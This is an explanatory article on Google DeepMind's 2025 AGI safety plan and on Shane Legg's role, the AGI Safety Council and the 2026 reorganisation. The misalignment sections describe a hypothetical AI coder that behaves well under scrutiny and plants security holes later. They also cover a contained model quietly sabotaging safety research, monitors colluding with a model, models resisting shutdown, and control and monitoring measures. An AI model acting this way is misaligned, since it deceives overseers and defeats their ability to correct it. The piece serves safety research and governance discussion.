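Developers of most technologies can release a product in stages and fix what goes wrong, but this does not work for severe harm, because the first incident could already be a catastrophe. However, precautions taken early rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes preparing now for dangers that foreseeable abilities could bring, and leaving others, including those specific to superintelligence, until more is known.

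They based their methods on five assumptions. The first is that developers will keep relying on more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. This approach has a strong record and, in their view, no mature alternative. If progress stalls, the plan becomes less relevant, but the danger also decreases. If a different approach replaces this one, much of the plan will no longer apply.

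"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also assumes that AI will not stop at human level. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882, and the paper finds no principled reason why other abilities should stop at the human maximum. People will therefore need help from AI to supervise AI.

The third assumption is that the timing is uncertain but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. Forecasts vary widely and move quickly. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore favours safeguards that developers can add to current systems at short notice.

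Fourth, AI that does AI research might speed up its own improvement. In Shah and colleagues' simple model, the efficiency of software, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1. λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Growth runs away if λ/β is greater than 1. The best available estimate of this ratio, from computer chess, is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Median estimates for several other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the need for experiments, which makes it overestimate growth, and assumes a fixed stock of computers, which makes it underestimate growth. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible.

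The last assumption is that general abilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. Such jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of AI and prepare for the next. The plan is most vulnerable here, because the assumption limits progress relative to those inputs, not over calendar time. If automated research multiplies the effort, several generations could pass in a few months, and safety research would have to speed up just as much. The authors say they cannot predict whether it will.

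### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks by who or what is at fault, because that determines which safeguards might work:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system against its developer's intent, for example a hacker who uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that survive human checking although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.
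- **Mistakes:** the system does not know that its action will cause harm, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, as when AI gradually takes over so many political and economic decisions that people lose control.

"Knowingly" here covers any cause of harm present in the system or its training, including a bias that the system could not put into words. Telling a joke about death to someone at a funeral would be a mistake if the system could not have known where the person was.

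The plan offers technical solutions only for misuse and misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, and the authors think ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, make severe harm from them much less likely. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which one company cannot create. Leaving out structural risks is the more serious exclusion because they include some of the largest dangers on the list.

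### Blocking misuse

The defence against misuse starts with a description of who might cause severe harm and which AI abilities would help them. The developer then sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model would significantly increase the danger, and tests each model against them. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a weapon with a model's help, so evaluators measure related knowledge and skills instead. They also have to bring out the model's full ability, because a low score may only reflect poor prompting. In one case that Shah and colleagues cite, access to tools and step-by-step reasoning raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

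If a model is below every threshold, no extra safeguards are necessary. If it exceeds one, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, watches for attempts at misuse and restricts the dangerous abilities to approved users. The developer also protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could retrain a stolen copy to remove its refusals. Deleting the dangerous knowledge would be better, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do it. AI can also help defenders, for instance by fixing flaws in power companies' software before attackers find them.

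A separate team then tries to break the safeguards. Real attackers may put in more effort, so the testers get advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

### Two defences against misalignment

In the plan, Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. One is a flawed specification, as in the boat race of 2017. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. They worry most about a combination of the two. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for the number of its code changes that go into use. The AI may learn to pursue that number for its own sake, write good code while people check it closely, and insert a security hole once it has more freedom. Shah and colleagues consider flawed rewards common and the necessary planning ability very likely to arise, but they rate the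 chance that training would produce such a long-term goal anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

The first line of defence is to train a model that does not have such goals. RLHF relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and they may lose that ability as AI improves. Amplified oversight is meant to restore it. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages written by an AI. If a second AI looks for flaws and points to a few suspect lines, the lawyer can quickly judge whether they defeat the purpose of the contract. In a method called debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers before a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors.

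Debate works only if telling a lie without getting caught is harder than refuting one, and this remains unproven. A dishonest debater could build an argument with one false step that neither side can locate. The experiments reviewed in the 2025 paper had mixed results. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A later one found that debate helped when strong human debaters took part but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

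Even reliable judgments cover only the cases someone has judged, so developers also search for inputs on which the model behaves badly and add them to its training.

The second line of defence assumes that training has failed. The developer treats the AI like an employee who might be working for an adversary, limiting its access and recording its actions. Automated monitors check its work and pass doubtful cases to more thorough review. These measures aim to contain a hostile model, but they cannot make it do its best. If AI takes over safety research, a hostile model could quietly do the job badly even while contained, whereas an aligned model would try to align its successor.

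### From safeguards to a safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together in an argument that a system is safe for a stated use. For misuse, the developer argues either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that its safeguards have withstood determined attack. Shah and colleagues describe four possible arguments for misalignment:

| Argument | Main evidence | Position in April 2025 |
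|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | tests of its abilities | suitable for the models of the time, perhaps not for long |
| People would notice harmful actions and stop them | trials in which testers make a model try to cause harm | must rule out monitors that collude with the model |
| Training gave the model the intended goal | the training process | hard to show for unfamiliar situations |
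| The model's inner workings produce only safe outputs | analysis of its mechanisms | far out of reach |

The first argument is the easiest to make, but it weakens as models become more capable. Nobody knows how to make the fourth, which would be the strongest. Developers of very capable models therefore have to rely largely on the second and third.

### Gaps, critics and revisions

Shah and colleagues call their plan a research agenda with many open problems, and consider governance at least as important as the technical work. If one company blocks dangerous uses and another does not, attackers will switch to the other's model. They also leave aside the possibility that a system's goals change as it learns during use, because they thought the models of early 2025 learned too little in this way for it to be a pressing risk.

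Outside researchers raised other objections when the paper came out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, told TechCrunch that AGI was too poorly defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. The authors name a level on the 2023 grid, but the grid does not specify how many tasks a system must master. They also deliberately leave the threshold for severe harm open.

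Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said that nobody had seen evidence of recursive improvement working. The paper's case for it did rest on economic models and surveys rather than a demonstration. His objection is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research, though this is not yet a runaway loop. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, thought it more realistic to worry about AI learning from inaccurate AI output and spreading the errors. This would be a mistake or a structural risk in the paper's terms, so the plan does little to address it.

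When the paper appeared, Google DeepMind was already applying the misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for testing models against capability thresholds. In September 2025 it revised the framework and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risks the April paper had listed under misuse. The revision also addressed misaligned models that might resist correction or shutdown. Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that reached certain thresholds, and it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

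## What the post involves in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has said little in public about what its Chief AGI Scientist does. Legg's main formal duty is to lead the AGI Safety Council, the company's internal body on AGI risks. He also sponsors the company's main AGI safety team, which other people run. In August 2026 Google changed Google DeepMind's leadership and did not mention him in the announcement. Six weeks later he took on a more public job as managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI.

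### The AGI Safety Council

Legg and three colleagues wrote *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that introduced the safety plan of April 2025. The post says that the council "analyzes AGI risk and best practices, making recommendations on safety measures". The council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an older review group chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who heads the company's work on responsibility. The two councils check AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, its published rules for developing AI.

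Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page gives Legg's council the narrower purpose of guarding against "extreme risks that could arise from powerful AGI systems in the future". Presumably Ibrahim and King would handle a biased product, while Legg would handle a model that might resist being shut down.

Somebody at Google DeepMind can block a model, though a body that makes recommendations may not be able to. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, "the appropriate corporate governance body" has to approve a safety case before general release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, ConductAtlas' digest of the rules. Version 2.0 of the framework also allowed Google DeepMind to pause a model's release or further development until adequate safeguards were ready. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes in that version,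 describes new, lower thresholds that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold.

Legg's council could be the approving body, or one of several. In describing the council, the company mentions neither a veto nor any member apart from Legg, and it does not explain what happens when a product team rejects the council's advice. There is no publicly known case of the council delaying a model. That is weak evidence that it lacks influence, since companies rarely publish internal disputes, but it leaves outsiders with no way to judge.

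Google loosened its AI Principles in February 2025, two months before the blog post, by removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A review against the principles therefore no longer covers that pledge. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, traces a long dispute with staff to that decision. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. He had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Nolan does not mention Legg or the council, and a military contract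 may fall outside a remit that concerns AGI.

### Who runs the safety team

A team update, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), gives Legg's role as "executive sponsor" and lists four leaders: Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. A recruitment notice, *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, has the same list of leaders. Biographies of Legg often say that he leads Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, but this is out of date. He led such a team at DeepMind before the merger.

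Shah leads the team. Dragan, also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, directs the larger safety and alignment organisation that includes it. An executive sponsor is usually a senior manager who backs a team, helps it get staff and money, and speaks for it among other executives, but doesn't assign its work. The team had reason to value one because it nearly doubled in under two years, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the part of 2024 that the update covers.

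One branch of the team works on alignment, including amplified oversight and the study of models' inner workings. The other develops the Frontier Safety Framework and tests models for dangerous abilities. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the team was now "fully in the midgame" and concentrating more on getting its methods into the systems that Google runs. They still recommended the 2025 plan as the best statement of the team's overall vision.

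Legg therefore has a stake in the team's success and some responsibility for whether the company listens to it. Credit for particular methods and results belongs to the researchers and the people who direct them.

### The reorganisation of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis explained the change in two notes to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis would hand over daily operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, would run Google DeepMind and report to Pichai, with the title of senior vice president rather than chief executive.

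Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up discoveries in science and engineering. Google is investing in it. Three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went with him, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

| Person | Before 5 August 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | chief executive of Google DeepMind | chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
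| Koray Kavukcuoglu | chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect of Google | senior vice president running Google DeepMind, and still chief AI architect |
| Jeff Dean | chief scientist for Google's AI research | head of a new company outside Google |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind | no change |

Neither note mentions Legg or names a successor to Dean. Constantin still gave Legg's title as Chief AGI Scientist in mid-September, so Legg kept it through the change. Hassabis now holds Legg's pre-merger title, chief scientist, at the level of the parent company.

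Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". That is close to the subject of Legg's job. Hassabis no longer runs a large organisation, so he has much more time for the questions Legg works on and can speak about them from a more senior position.

Google has not said publicly whom Legg reports to. He most likely reports to Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, but Pichai's list of what Kavukcuoglu would oversee does not include AGI safety. It covers Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Legg could also report to Hassabis, who is chair, but one engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before August, which makes that less likely.

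If Legg reports to Kavukcuoglu, the person who would hear the council's warnings about a model is also the person under the most pressure to ship it. In a memo that Axios quoted, Kavukcuoglu said his "primary focus" was finding the clearest path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, and asked for "absolute intention and velocity". Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, according to Nolan, and on one independent index Google's best available model ranked behind those of at least five competitors.

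Three engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that the reorganisation moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and cost the lab some of its independence. A Google spokesperson denied this and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research, though the company has an interest in saying so. Nobody disputes that the unit no longer has a chief executive or that a founder no longer runs it.

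### The DeepMind Institute

Legg and Hassabis appeared together again on 16 September, when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute. Its three directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Legg is also managing editor, the first post he is known to have held that consists mainly of addressing the public. According to 凤凰网, he told the Financial Times that a broader discussion was needed now that people were beginning to take powerful general AI seriously. The institute would present DeepMind's technical research in a form more people could follow, and invite outside experts to take part.

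In their launch essay, the directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition is closer to what Legg calls full AGI than to the Minimal AGI in his 2028 forecast. The directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

The home page of the DeepMind Institute carried four other essays at the launch:

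- Shah and Dragan argued for keeping AI reasoning readable, so that people can check it for scheming and deception.
- Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for dealing with the economic disruption AI might cause.
- Stephen Cave proposed a cautious form of utopian thinking that draws on the disasters of the twentieth century.
- Hassabis set out a system for testing frontier models, in an essay he had already published on X.

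Legg also reportedly set up a group on the economics of AGI in 2026. The essay by Jacobs and Imas is consistent with that report but does not confirm it, because the home page mentions no such group and links their work to Legg only through his role as editor.

The site carries a disclaimer that the essays reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". The directors also expect contributors to disagree, and one early essay is an example. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can, whereas Legg's test for Minimal AGI was designed for a single system. Legg and Agüera y Arcas had already disagreed in 2023 over whether chatbots were AGI.

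The disclaimer is harder to apply to Hassabis's essay, because he is the chief scientist of Alphabet and was proposing rules that would bind his own company. Readers can reasonably treat the essay as a sign of what Google might accept, even though the company has not adopted it as policy.

### Slowing down AI releases

Legg favoured regulation before the institute existed. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), he called AGI "a very powerful technology" that "can and should be regulated". The political mood was against regulation. Two months earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

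On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry must slow down by releasing frontier models more slowly, without pausing development altogether. Legg told the Financial Times that week that AI was advancing very fast and that its capabilities must not outrun safety. He called Amodei's idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and added that people still needed to discuss seriously how to carry it out.

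Legg answered guardedly, without endorsing the proposal, naming a length of delay or committing Google to anything. His answer is still notable because his chief executive had told the same staff in August, "We have to accelerate all this work". Manyika took a position between the two, saying that the only AI race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right.

*Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) summarises Hassabis's essay, which is more specific. An American-led standards body would test the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body would first design tests with the companies and later write its own, keeping them secret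 so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the leading developers might slow down together.

Shah and Dragan would restrict the design of models rather than their timing. They worried that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become less transparent, and thought competition weakened companies' incentive to reverse the decline. Their proposals include limiting "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace, and requiring developers to show that people can monitor a less transparent model just as well. Companies could keep building more capable systems as long as they designed them to stay readable.

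Google was behind its main competitors that summer, so it stood to gain from slower releases and from criticism of an OpenAI model. That is a fair reason to look closely at the details of any scheme it supports. Google's commercial interest explains Legg's own view less well, since he was warning about an arms race in 2011, when DeepMind had no product and Google did not own it.

Other people want more restraint than either Legg or Hassabis has proposed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the testing plan, welcomes it as an improvement but calls it "the least you could do". It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thought everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. Companies can agree on testing more easily than on delay, because a company that delays alone falls behind the others.

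An American body would also have no direct authority over models that companies build and use elsewhere. Manyika told Curi (*Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026) that he did not know how to think about safety country by country. In the same interview, Legg described science as a global community in which a breakthrough might come from China, Japan or the United States. He was talking about the benefits of AI for research, but anyone planning a slowdown would also have to account for breakthroughs in different countries.
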